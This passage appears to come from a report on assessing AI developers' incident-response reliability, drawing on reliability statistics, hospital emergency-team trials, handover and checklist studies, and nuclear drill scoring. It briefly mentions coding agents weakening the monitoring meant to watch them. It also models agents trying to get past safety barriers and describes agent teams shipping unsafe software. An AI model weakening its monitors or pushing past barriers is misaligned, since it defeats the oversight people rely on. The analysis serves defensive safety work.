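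A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed. Under the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than the average American driver requires about 275 million miles without a death. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a Bayesian analysis in which 69 million miles suffice if the assessor was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. An AI developer would struggle to justify that much confidence in a new incident team, because there is no long record of similar teams handling similar models.

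Bishop and his co-authors recommend making a more modest claim, about the next stretch of operation, and expanding a rollout only as the record of failure-free operation grows. With one of the standard priors, a team that has handled 20 demands without failing has a 51% chance of handling the next 20 without failing. After 299 demands without a failure, its chance of handling the next 20 without failing is 94%. A developer could use such figures to decide how many customers get a new model in its first month.

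These figures assume that the next demands will resemble the last ones, but a new model may change the demands. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car maker that replaces its software with a new version after 69 million clean miles. If the maker is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no more testing. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more clean miles. In another driving example, from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting replaced only about 120 in the new one. AI developers release new models every few months, so a large part of an incident team's record will concern models that customers no longer use.

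Results can also be correlated. Twenty drills on weekday afternoons, with the same staff and much the same scenario, may provide little more evidence than one drill. In the extreme case, a process either passes every drill in a series or fails every one. A process that fails 14% of demands then has an 86% chance of a clean record, however long the series is. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered a sceptic who allows even a small chance of such correlation. In the worst case, the sceptic's confidence that the software is reliable rises as clean tests accumulate, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. After enough flawless tests, it becomes easier to believe that the tests are too easy, or that the scoring misses failures, than that the software is so good.

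That result comes from choosing the most pessimistic beliefs the sceptic's doubts allow, so it isn't a reason to stop running drills. Varying the drills and checking the scoring is more useful than adding another twenty drills of the same kind.

### Chains and backups

If each of the four steps up to containment succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all four succeed 0.95^4 = 81% of the time. People often test the steps separately, so they don't know whether the same demands defeat more than one of them. If the same 5% of demands defeat every step, the chain works 95% of the time, and if the failures never coincide, it works 80% of the time. So for a chain like this, 81% is close to the worst possible figure, provided that each 95% is right.

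Multiplying the lower bounds for each step in a chain gives too pessimistic a bound for the whole chain. Suppose each of four steps has passed twenty separate tests. Under the 3/n rule, each step's success rate could be as low as 86%, and multiplying the four bounds gives 55%. But all four rates are unlikely to be that low at once, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds the pessimism. If the steps are independent, the correct bound for the chain is 86%, the same as for twenty drills of the whole response without a failure. The full drills are still better evidence, because they include the handovers between steps and don't require anyone to assume independence.

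Backups are far more sensitive to shared causes. Imagine two channels for waking the person on duty, each of which fails 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a login service they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With q for the failure rate of each channel and β for the shared fraction:

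P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)² = 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.7%

The true figure is nearly three times the one that assumes independence, and most of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third channel with the same weakness reduces it only to about 0.5%, whereas three independent channels would reduce it to 0.0125%. These figures don't account for Perrow's warning that added safeguards can themselves cause accidents.

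Channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose nine-tenths of incidents are ordinary and the rest are hard, and two monitors that don't affect each other each miss 1% of the ordinary ones and 41% of the hard ones. Each monitor misses 5% of incidents overall, but both miss the same incident about 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent overall.

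An incident that nobody imagined is likely to be hard for every monitor to detect. It may also disable the monitors itself, as when OpenAI's coding agents weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. An average value of β from past incidents would be of little use in either case.

A developer also can't find out through drills whether its backups are independent. It would take about 425 drills without a joint failure to show that both channels fail together on less than 0.7% of demands. Butler and Finelli give a more extreme example from software, in which two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours could run for a century without failing together and still be a thousand times more likely to fail together than if they were independent. An engineer would learn more by listing what the channels have in common, including the power supply and the person who configured them.

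### Hidden faults

A backup pager can be broken for months before anyone needs it. If such faults appear at random, λ times a year on average, and only a test reveals them, then with T years between tests the pager is dead for this fraction of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT), or about λT/2 when tests are frequent

If a fault appears once in two years on average (λ = 0.5) and someone repairs it as soon as a test finds it, yearly tests leave the pager dead 21% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 2%. Keeping it below 5% requires a test roughly every ten weeks, and few other improvements to reliability take so little work.

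Testing more often can make a channel less available, since a test may take it out of use. If each test takes two hours, daily testing leaves the channel unavailable more than 8% of the time, mostly because of the tests. The best interval in this example is about eleven days, which leaves the channel unavailable 1.5% of the time in total.

The formula assumes that the test can reveal every fault. A test message shows that the pager rings, but not that the person who answers knows how to stop a model. If the routine test can't reveal a fifth of the faults, then five years after installation there is a 39% chance that the channel has at least one of them, however many tests it has passed. Only a fuller drill or a real emergency would reveal such a fault.

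Faults may also arrive on a schedule, because AI developers often change their models and tools, and each change can break something. If there are six releases a year, each with a one-in-twelve chance of disabling the channel, the average is again one fault in two years. If the monthly test falls just before each release, every fault lasts nearly a month and the channel is out of action about 4% of the time, twice what the formula gives. Six tests a year, each immediately after a release, would reduce that downtime to nearly zero.

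Even 4% may be too hopeful, because it is an average over the whole year. The channel is most likely to be broken in the days after a release, when a new model is also most likely to do something strange and people may need the channel.

### Queues and spare capacity

A channel that works perfectly is of little use if everyone who could respond is busy. To estimate how long an incident waits, engineers use the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician Agner Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. It needs the number of teams c, the average time S to handle an incident, and the average workload a, which is the arrival rate multiplied by S:

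Chance of waiting = A / (A + B)

where A = a^c / (c! × (1 − a/c)) and B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

Mean wait = chance of waiting × S / (c − a)

Suppose three teams are available round the clock, an incident takes eight hours on average, and 4.5 incidents arrive each day. Then a is 1.5, meaning that on average half the teams are busy. A is 1.125 and B is 3.625, so 24% of incidents have to wait, and the mean wait over all incidents is 0.237 × 8 / 1.5, or about 1.3 hours. The same calculation for other workloads gives:

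| Teams | Incidents a day | Time each team is busy | Incidents that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 5% | 11 minutes |
| 3 | 4.5 | 50% | 24% | 1.3 hours |
| 3 | 8.1 | 90% | 82% | 22 hours |
| 4 | 8.1 | 68% | 39% | 2.4 hours |

Raising the workload from 50% to 90% of capacity less than doubles the number of incidents but makes the average wait about seventeen times longer. Incidents arrive unevenly, and teams can't save idle time for later, so a busy operation takes a long time to clear any backlog. Adding a fourth team at the higher workload cuts the average wait by about 90%. A manager who judged that team by how busy it was would see it idle a third of the time and might abolish it.

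A strict deadline requires more spare capacity than one might expect. If an incident must reach a free team within fifteen minutes, three teams that are busy half the time will miss the deadline on 23% of incidents. To keep misses to 5%, they can be busy little more than a quarter of the time. They can do other work the rest of the time, as long as they can drop it at once.

Unforeseen incidents also tend to take longer to handle. At 8.1 incidents a day, if the average handling time rises from eight hours to nine, three teams can no longer keep up and the queue grows without limit. With four teams, the mean wait would be about five hours. Such a slowdown is quite likely at an AI developer whose staff use the company's own models to search logs and sort alerts, because pausing a faulty model takes away one of their tools.

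The formula's most doubtful assumption is that incidents arrive independently, since one faulty release can cause many at once. Suppose that incidents come in batches of twelve, one batch every 64 hours, and that each occupies one team for exactly eight hours. Three teams are again busy half the time. But the teams can start on only three incidents from each batch immediately, while three wait eight hours, three wait 16 and three wait 24. The mean wait is 12 hours, whereas the formula gives 1.3 hours for the same workload.

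A cluster can be less of a problem if somebody recognises that all twelve reports have the same cause, because one repair may then deal with all of them. But someone needs time to compare the reports, which is hard to find when every team is already working on its own report.

Borrowed staff can be as useful as permanent ones in a cluster. In the example, a permanent fourth team reduces the mean wait from 12 hours to 8. Three teams from another department that arrive eight hours late reduce it by the same amount, and they can do other work the rest of the time. This supports Woods's advice to find out how long help takes to arrive. The calculation assumes that the borrowed staff are competent at the job, which a developer would have to check.

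### When nobody knows what kind of demand is coming

An assessor can still do something with a calculation whose assumptions may be wrong, by including the doubt. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, propose a simple limit on the chance that the next demand ends in failure:

risk ≤ P × q_low + (1 − P) × q_high

Here P is the probability that the safety claim is correct, q_low is the claimed failure rate, and q_high is the worst rate that seems believable if the claim is wrong. In their example, an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in a billion demands, but thinks it could fail once in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The limit is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed rate.

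Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its incident team's process fails on at most 1% of demands, but thinks it could fail on up to half of them if that is wrong. The chance of failure on any one demand is then at most 5.9%. Claiming a failure rate ten times lower, with the same confidence, only reduces this limit to 5.1%. Becoming 95% sure of the original rate reduces it to about 3.5%. At this stage, checking whether the claim is true is therefore more useful than claiming a lower failure rate.

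The obvious objection is that somebody has to make up P and q_high. Bishop and his co-authors would base them on how often, and how badly, safety claims in an industry have turned out wrong, but AI has little history of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. They answered that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes a similar view of AI developers' arguments that a model cannot assist serious cyberattacks. It suggests that putting a probability on that conclusion would help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

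Such numbers are probably most dependable for ruling out excessive confidence. Suppose that one demand in ten is unlike anything in the drills, and that the developer assumes nothing about how its team would cope with such demands. Twenty drills without a failure then put the upper limit on the failure rate at 23%, and 299 put it at 11%. No number of further drills of the same kind can bring it below 10%. The one-in-ten share is a guess, but an assessor can try several values and see whether any is consistent with a claim of 99% reliability. Regulators have limited the reliability that can be claimed for similar reasons. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looked.

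Engineers can also rely on a comparison between designs when the inputs are inaccurate, but only if they try a range of inputs. With two channels that each fail 5% of the time, halving the share of failures with a common cause works slightly better than adding a third channel. Above a failure rate of about 6% per channel, adding the third channel works better. An engineer who isn't sure whether the rate is 4% or 8% shouldn't use this comparison to choose between the two changes.

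Other comparisons are far more robust. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI agents that must complete several steps to do something dangerous. An agent might have to get past four barriers, with a 1% chance of success on each attempt and 100 attempts in all. If it keeps its progress after each failure, it gets through about 1.8% of the time. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance is less than one in a million. A developer could aim for the second result by cutting off all of an agent's access after any blocked attempt.

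The comparison assumes that the agent's chance of passing each barrier never rises above 1%, whatever it has learned from earlier failures, and that no single undiscovered weakness opens several barriers at once. A capable agent might violate both assumptions. The reset should still be safer, since losing progress doesn't help an agent, but nobody can calculate beforehand how much safer.

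## Trials of response teams, handovers and training

Calculations like these need measured success rates. Hospitals are the best place to look for them, because they have emergencies every week and can compare results with and without a new team, routine or course. In the best studies, hospitals are chosen at random to get the change. Many others only compare the same hospitals before and after, so anything else that improved in the meantime makes the change look more effective than it is.

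### Medical emergency teams

Hospital patients whose hearts stop have often shown signs of trouble for hours beforehand. A traditional cardiac arrest team comes once the heart has stopped, but ward staff can call a medical emergency team earlier, when a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure or alertness crosses a set limit or when they are simply worried. The medical emergency team is probably medicine's closest equivalent to an AI developer's incident team.

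*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the best-known test, the MERIT trial, which randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. Staff at the 12 hospitals had four months of lectures, videotapes and reminders, and their identity badges listed the criteria for calling the team. Over the next six months, they called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

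The trial was too small to show that the teams were useless. The researchers had calculated that 18 hospitals would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in bad outcomes. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, explain that bad outcomes were rarer than expected and that hospitals differed from one another more than expected. Based on the trial's figures, detecting that reduction would have taken more than 100 hospitals.

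The trial may also have hidden a benefit by counting every unplanned move to intensive care as a bad outcome, since moving a very sick patient there is often what a good team should do. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it judged its incident team by how rarely anyone had to shut down a model.

The trial also gives reason to doubt studies without a comparison group. Across all 23 hospitals, with and without new teams, cardiac arrests fell from 2.08 to 1.47 per 1,000 admissions between the baseline period and the trial, and unexpected deaths fell from 1.63 to 1.11. Researchers who tracked only the hospitals with new teams could have mistaken this general improvement for an effect of the teams.

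### When nobody calls

In the 12 hospitals, staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If staff called at the same rate for all patients who needed the team, its reliability on demand could not exceed 30%, however skilled its members were. The true rate may be higher, since the figure leaves out patients who recovered on the ward because somebody called in time.

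*Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) gives other figures from the same trial. It reports that staff failed to call the emergency team before 30% of the cardiac arrests in which the patient had met the calling criteria for more than 15 minutes, and failed to call it in half of the incidents that led to an unexpected death or an unplanned intensive care admission. These figures are hard to reconcile with the trial's headline figure, but by either account staff often failed to call.

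Buist and colleagues describe one such failure at their own hospital, Dandenong, in suburban Melbourne. In 2001 a previously healthy 47-year-old man died there after a chest operation. He had met the criteria for calling the team during the 14 hours after surgery, and the hospital had had a team for about five years. Nurses recorded the abnormal readings and contacted a junior doctor, who came promptly and began treatment. The four junior doctors responsible for him in turn were all worried and knew he met the criteria, but each passed the problem to the next shift or to a more senior doctor. The nurses were reluctant to bypass the doctors, and everyone thought he looked too well for an emergency call. The hospital's criteria included staff concern, which was broad enough to cover any unforeseen problem, but this did not help.

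The hospital then taught the case to every new doctor, ran a six-day course that included simulator practice, and gave intensive care nurses a role in supporting the wards. From 2000 to 2005, cardiac arrests fell from 2.4 to 0.66 per 1,000 admissions, or about 24% a year (95% confidence interval 19% to 29%). Buist and colleagues admit they had no comparison hospital. They had also encouraged doctors to record when a dying patient should not be resuscitated, which alone would reduce the number of arrests.

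Dandenong's staff made 311 calls for 35,644 admissions in 2005, or 8.7 per 1,000, which is about the same rate as in the MERIT hospitals. A higher call rate therefore does not seem to explain Dandenong's fall in arrests. If the team caused the improvement, it was probably because staff called earlier or for the right patients.

Other evidence favours calling the team more often. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports lower mortality at a hospital that spent 12 months preparing and called its team 48.7 times per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate. But patients recovering from major surgery are more likely to need a team than the average patient, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

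Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2009) later analysed the MERIT data in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*. They looked at the share of calls that staff made before an arrest or death. For every 10% increase in that share, there were 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6) and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths (0.5 to 1.4). They found no such relationship for the trial's combined outcome. Part of the association may come from how early calls are defined, because a hospital with fewer arrests for any reason makes fewer calls about arrests, so a larger share of its calls count as early.

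### What later reviews concluded

Reviewers have reached different conclusions about rapid response teams, depending on which studies they trusted. *Effectiveness of Rapid Response Teams on Rates of In-Hospital Cardiopulmonary Arrest* (Solomon, Corwin and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies, including before-and-after comparisons, and found 12% fewer deaths and 38% fewer cardiac arrests where hospitals had teams. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024), written for an international resuscitation body, grouped studies by design. Of the 56 studies without randomisation, 39 found significantly fewer cardiac arrests, but none of the three randomised trials did.

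In one of those trials, hospital wards in a middle-income country introduced a response team. After the researchers adjusted for changes over time and for similarities between patients on the same ward, the odds that a patient needed resuscitation were the same with and without the team (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.48). The interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. Without those adjustments, the team appeared to have a clear benefit, because the share of patients who needed resuscitation fell from 4.86% to 3.61% after it was introduced.

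*Association of Rapid Response Teams With Hospital Mortality in Medicare Patients* (2022) covered 56 American hospitals and adjusted for the trend in death rates before each hospital introduced its team. According to a summary by AONL, an American association of nursing leaders, teams were not associated with fewer deaths overall. Mortality was lower than expected at four hospitals and higher than expected at two.

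AHRQ's *Failure To Rescue*, a review by the US government's agency for healthcare research, concluded that response systems may greatly reduce deaths and cardiac arrests. However, it rated the evidence as weak, and none of the recent American studies it examined was randomised. It also describes a 2021 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, which relied on the randomised trials and found little or no difference in deaths. Allan and colleagues made a weak recommendation that hospitals consider response systems, and noted that systems with more calls and more senior doctors seemed to do better. An AI developer should not assume from this evidence that creating an incident team will, by itself, reduce harm.

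### Automatic warnings and dedicated staff

Software might call for help when staff are slow to do so. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a randomised trial, with 19,116 patients at one American hospital, in which software sent real-time alerts to the nurse manager. The software identified patients at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care, but the patients it flagged died or moved to intensive care equally often whether or not the nurse manager received the alerts.

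A later system called CONCERN, described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, did much better. It infers how worried nurses are about a patient from when and how often they check on them, and gives the whole care team an hourly risk score. In a cluster-randomised trial covering about 60,900 hospital encounters, patients whose care team received the scores had a 36% lower risk of death. The nurse manager may have been the wrong recipient in the earlier trial, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to be sure.

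CONCERN relies on signs that experienced people are uneasy, and they may be uneasy before they can name the problem. An AI developer could try something similar by noticing when several engineers keep returning to the same logs. Nobody has shown that this would work, and it would miss any failure that no engineer found odd.

Good responders also need to be available when called. Dukes, Bunch and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Rapid Response Teams at Top-Performing Hospitals for In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, interviewed 158 staff at nine hospitals. PSQH's *Top Rapid Response Teams Have Increased Autonomy* reports that responders at the best-performing hospitals had no competing duties, and that anyone caring for a patient could call them without fear of reprisal. The Berkeley researchers saw similar features on aircraft carriers, but interviews at nine hospitals can't show that either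 feature saves lives. Many other hospitals borrow responders from intensive care, and AHRQ found too little evidence to say whether this endangers the patients they leave behind.

### Handovers

A warning can also get lost when one shift replaces another, as happened repeatedly at Dandenong. The I-PASS programme gives doctors a fixed order for handing over each patient: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of things to do, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points. Hospitals that adopt the programme also train staff, watch handovers and give feedback.

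*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, published in 2014, covers 10,740 admissions before and after researchers introduced the I-PASS handoff program in nine hospitals. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Preventable harm fell 30%. Six of the nine hospitals had a significant reduction in errors.

The study was not randomised, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes. But the researchers also tracked harm that nobody could have prevented, which better handovers should not affect. HospiMedica's *Improved Patient Handoffs Reduce Hospital Errors* reports that the rate of such harm stayed at about three events per 100 admissions. That makes it less likely that the patients had become healthier or that the researchers had become less thorough in looking for harm. It doesn't rule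 out that care also improved in some other way at the same time.

The researchers also examined handover documents and listened to recordings to check whether doctors had changed what they did. They found that doctors included all the planned elements more often, without taking longer over each handover. MERIT's organisers, by contrast, left each hospital to keep the system going during the trial and did not assess how well the hospitals did this.

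In *I-PASS this patient to you*, Boston Children's Hospital describes how the investigators later extended I-PASS to 32 hospitals of various kinds, including some that treat adults. Harvard Medical School reports that harmful events fell by nearly half over three years. Both institutions employ the programme's creators. The new study also relied on harm that frontline staff reported. This is weaker evidence than the 2014 study's active search for errors, because enthusiasm for a programme can affect what people report. Still, the larger sample makes it less likely that I-PASS works only in a few children's hospitals.

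I-PASS has an advantage over an emergency team because staff use it at the end of a shift, without anyone first having to decide that something is wrong. An AI developer's on-call engineers could use the same kind of routine, with the outgoing engineer naming any unexplained behaviour and the point at which to pause the model.

### Checklists and team training in surgery

Requiring checks at a fixed moment is not always enough, as the history of the surgical checklist shows. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's checklist stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm points such as the patient's identity and the expected blood loss. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals around the world, comparing 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths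 fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each one adopted it. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving of deaths in the first study.

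Several things could explain the difference. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, and three months may be too short for new habits to form. The pilot hospitals had also volunteered, and each had a local team promoting the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time, but Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on medical error, suspected that many surgical teams had not actually used it. Someone can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing. An assessor who counts completed forms at an AI developer could be misled in the same way.

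The US Veterans Health Administration closed operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together in briefing each other, challenging colleagues and using checklists, and then coached them for a year. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had taken part with 34 that had not yet done so. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals (95% confidence interval 9% to 24%) and by 7% in the others, though the 7% fall could be due to chance. Each additional three months of the programme was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

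This comparison is better evidence than a simple before-and-after study, since general improvements in surgery should have affected both groups. But the trained hospitals were not chosen at random, and those that went first may have been keener to improve. The programme also combined training, checklists, briefings and coaching, so a developer can't tell from the results which part to copy.

### Phishing training

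Many companies send employees fake phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to steal passwords, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This is probably the most common rehearsal of a security threat in ordinary office work. In 2025 Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues published a randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a large American hospital system received ten simulated attacks over eight months. Employees in the training groups fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who got no lesson. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

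Most people who reached the lesson spent a minute or less on it. Employees who completed an interactive version did better later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Anyone who had not clicked saw no lesson, so at any given time much of the workforce was getting no training from the exercise.

An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It found that this kind of training did not make people more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. Overconfidence may be one reason. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study that included interviews with 25 employees, suggests that the training may cause it.

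Lain and colleagues also found that when employees could report suspicious emails, the company detected new attacks quickly, the extra work was manageable, and people kept reporting over long periods. One report can protect everyone if someone acts on it, so the company doesn't need every employee to spot every attack. An AI developer might therefore benefit more from giving staff an easy way to report strange behaviour by a model than from another compulsory course on recognising it.

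### Teams of AI agents

All of these studies involve human teams, but AI developers increasingly assign work to groups of AI agents, which may also fail to act on a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, across five Anthropic models. In each team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight others. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

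In one task the agents had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible with the data they had. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished software caught. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and only 5 and 1 for the other two models.

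Greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, agents built a news recommender from data in which the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves or how a team behaved on another task.

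Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changing the teams. The table below gives the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across all five models. The safety lead was one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The safety specification was a document the project manager wrote before dividing up the work.

| Arrangement | Sepsis software | News recommender |
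|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Teams improved reliably only when they had both a lead and a specification, and even then the gap on the recommender did not fully close. On average, a lead alone had almost no effect on the recommender. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, a separate ethics lead was enough to raise teams of one older model above the single agent's score, and adding a specification raised the teams' score further.

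Review by other agents was unreliable, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, the gap remained when either every agent was told that it was personally responsible for safety or agents were required to escalate concerns to the project manager.

The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete sepsis software on real data, seen that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. In ordinary teams, an agent noticed harm in about 27% of runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the recommender. An escalation rule can't do much in the remaining runs, because no agent has noticed any harm to escalate.

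On the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents shrank by 84% once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. On the recommender it shrank by only 16%, so diffusion of responsibility may not be the main cause there. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but could not do the same with the behaviours, so the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. It hardly changed how often agents tested the software or noticed harm, and probably made them more cautious from the start.

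Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their target because a higher safety score was not always better overall. Software that treated every patient would catch every case, but it would also treat many people who didn't need it. They studied only Anthropic's models, and the agents were building software, not handling an emergency. Even so, the agents behaved much like the doctors at Dandenong. Each did their own part of the job, and nobody took charge of the whole problem. The same remedy might not work equally well for both, because the doctors had to worry about hierarchy while the agents were probably keeping to their instructions.

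### Familiar emergencies

The hospital studies covered frequent, familiar emergencies, which seriously limits their use for judging preparations for the unforeseen. Every MERIT hospital had more than 20,000 admissions a year, so at 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions its staff called an emergency team at least three times a week. Ward staff knew which measurements to watch, and doctors had treated thousands of similar patients. A new AI model has no agreed list of measurements to watch, so an AI incident team facing something new is likely to succeed less often than the hospital teams did.

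The failures in these trials carry over to organisations with unpredictable systems better than most of the successes do. If nurses with the criteria printed on their badges often did not call a team in the same building, engineers with a vaguer problem and no printed criteria will probably hesitate too. A formal rule can also result in nobody calling the team, as in OpenAI's monitoring episodes. I-PASS is one of the few successes that might carry over well, because staff can use a structured handover without knowing what kind of emergency is coming.

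AI developers can't repeat MERIT on a larger scale, because far fewer than 100 companies build the most advanced models, and each has fewer emergencies than a hospital. But a developer could run a smaller experiment on whether people call for help, by planting harmless anomalies in its logs and randomly varying whether engineers have a named safety lead to contact. If engineers without a lead reported 30% of the anomalies and those with one reported 60%, about 40 anomalies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would not measure what the incident team did after the call, and engineers who knew about the experiment might become suspicious of every oddity. Outside medicine, researchers have also used random assignment to study auditors and safety inspections.

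## Drills, simulators and deliberately caused faults

A nuclear plant may run for decades without an emergency serious enough to require an evacuation, so almost all the evidence about how its staff would cope with one comes from rehearsal. Scoring many drills gives an estimate of how often staff succeed, while a single drill can expose a particular fault, such as an out-of-date phone number. These aims conflict, because staff usually fail the drills that expose faults, and they want to pass when they are being scored.

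### Scoring nuclear drills

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored emergency drills at every American nuclear plant since 2000. Staff in a drill must classify the emergency by severity, notify state and local authorities, and recommend what the public should do, such as evacuate. Each task is one scored opportunity, and staff succeed if they complete it accurately and on time, generally within 15 minutes. The table gives the three current indicators, from NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024).

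| Indicator | How the NRC computes it | Green | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill performance | Successes as a share of all opportunities in drills and real events over two years | 90% or more | 70% to under 90% | Under 70% |
| Drill participation | Share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill or real event in the last two years | 80% or more | 60% to under 80% | Under 60% |
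| Facilities and equipment | Times in a quarter that a fault blocked an important emergency function for over a week, with no substitute | None | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |

Plants that score green get only routine inspections, while those that score white or yellow get extra attention. The NRC set no red band for these indicators because it had no risk calculation linking a poor drill score to the point at which a plant should shut down.

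The NRC estimated that a plant with one reactor would have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 in the two-year window. Twelve failures would give a score of exactly 90%, which is green, and a thirteenth would turn it white. The plant could then return to green by holding extra drills, since ten more successes would bring it to 117 out of 130, or 90%. Some NRC staff worried about this, but the agency came to see it as an advantage, because practice is what a struggling team needs. However, the extra drills make the score a worse estimate of how the team would have performed before them.

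Without the participation indicator, a plant could send the same few people to every drill and coach them through rehearsals beforehand. A person's attendance counts towards the indicator only if the plant also counts that drill's results towards its performance score.

The NRC introduced the equipment indicator in January 2025. Before that, it scored the share of warning sirens that passed regular tests, but local authorities are replacing sirens with messages sent to phones and other devices. The new indicator's one-week limit runs from when staff discover a fault, so a backup that had been broken for months would not count if staff fixed it within six days of noticing. The NRC also considered scoring call-out tests, which show whether emergency staff respond when summoned, but decided against it because plants ran the tests so differently and no rule required them. As a result, none of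 the three indicators measures whether staff would respond to a call-out at night.

### Why almost every plant passes

In 2006 GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, reviewed more than 30,000 results from all the NRC's safety indicators, including those for drills. Fewer than 1% were outside the green band, although the NRC had expected about 5% of plants to miss each threshold. No plant had ever missed the threshold for drill participation. At one plant the public alert system had always scored green, yet inspectors found that it did not always work.

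The scores have since become even more uniform. According to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the average number of results outside green fell by 86% from 2000–2014 to 2015–2024. All of those results in the later period involved a disturbance in a reactor's operation, so no plant's drill performance score can have fallen below 90% in those ten years.

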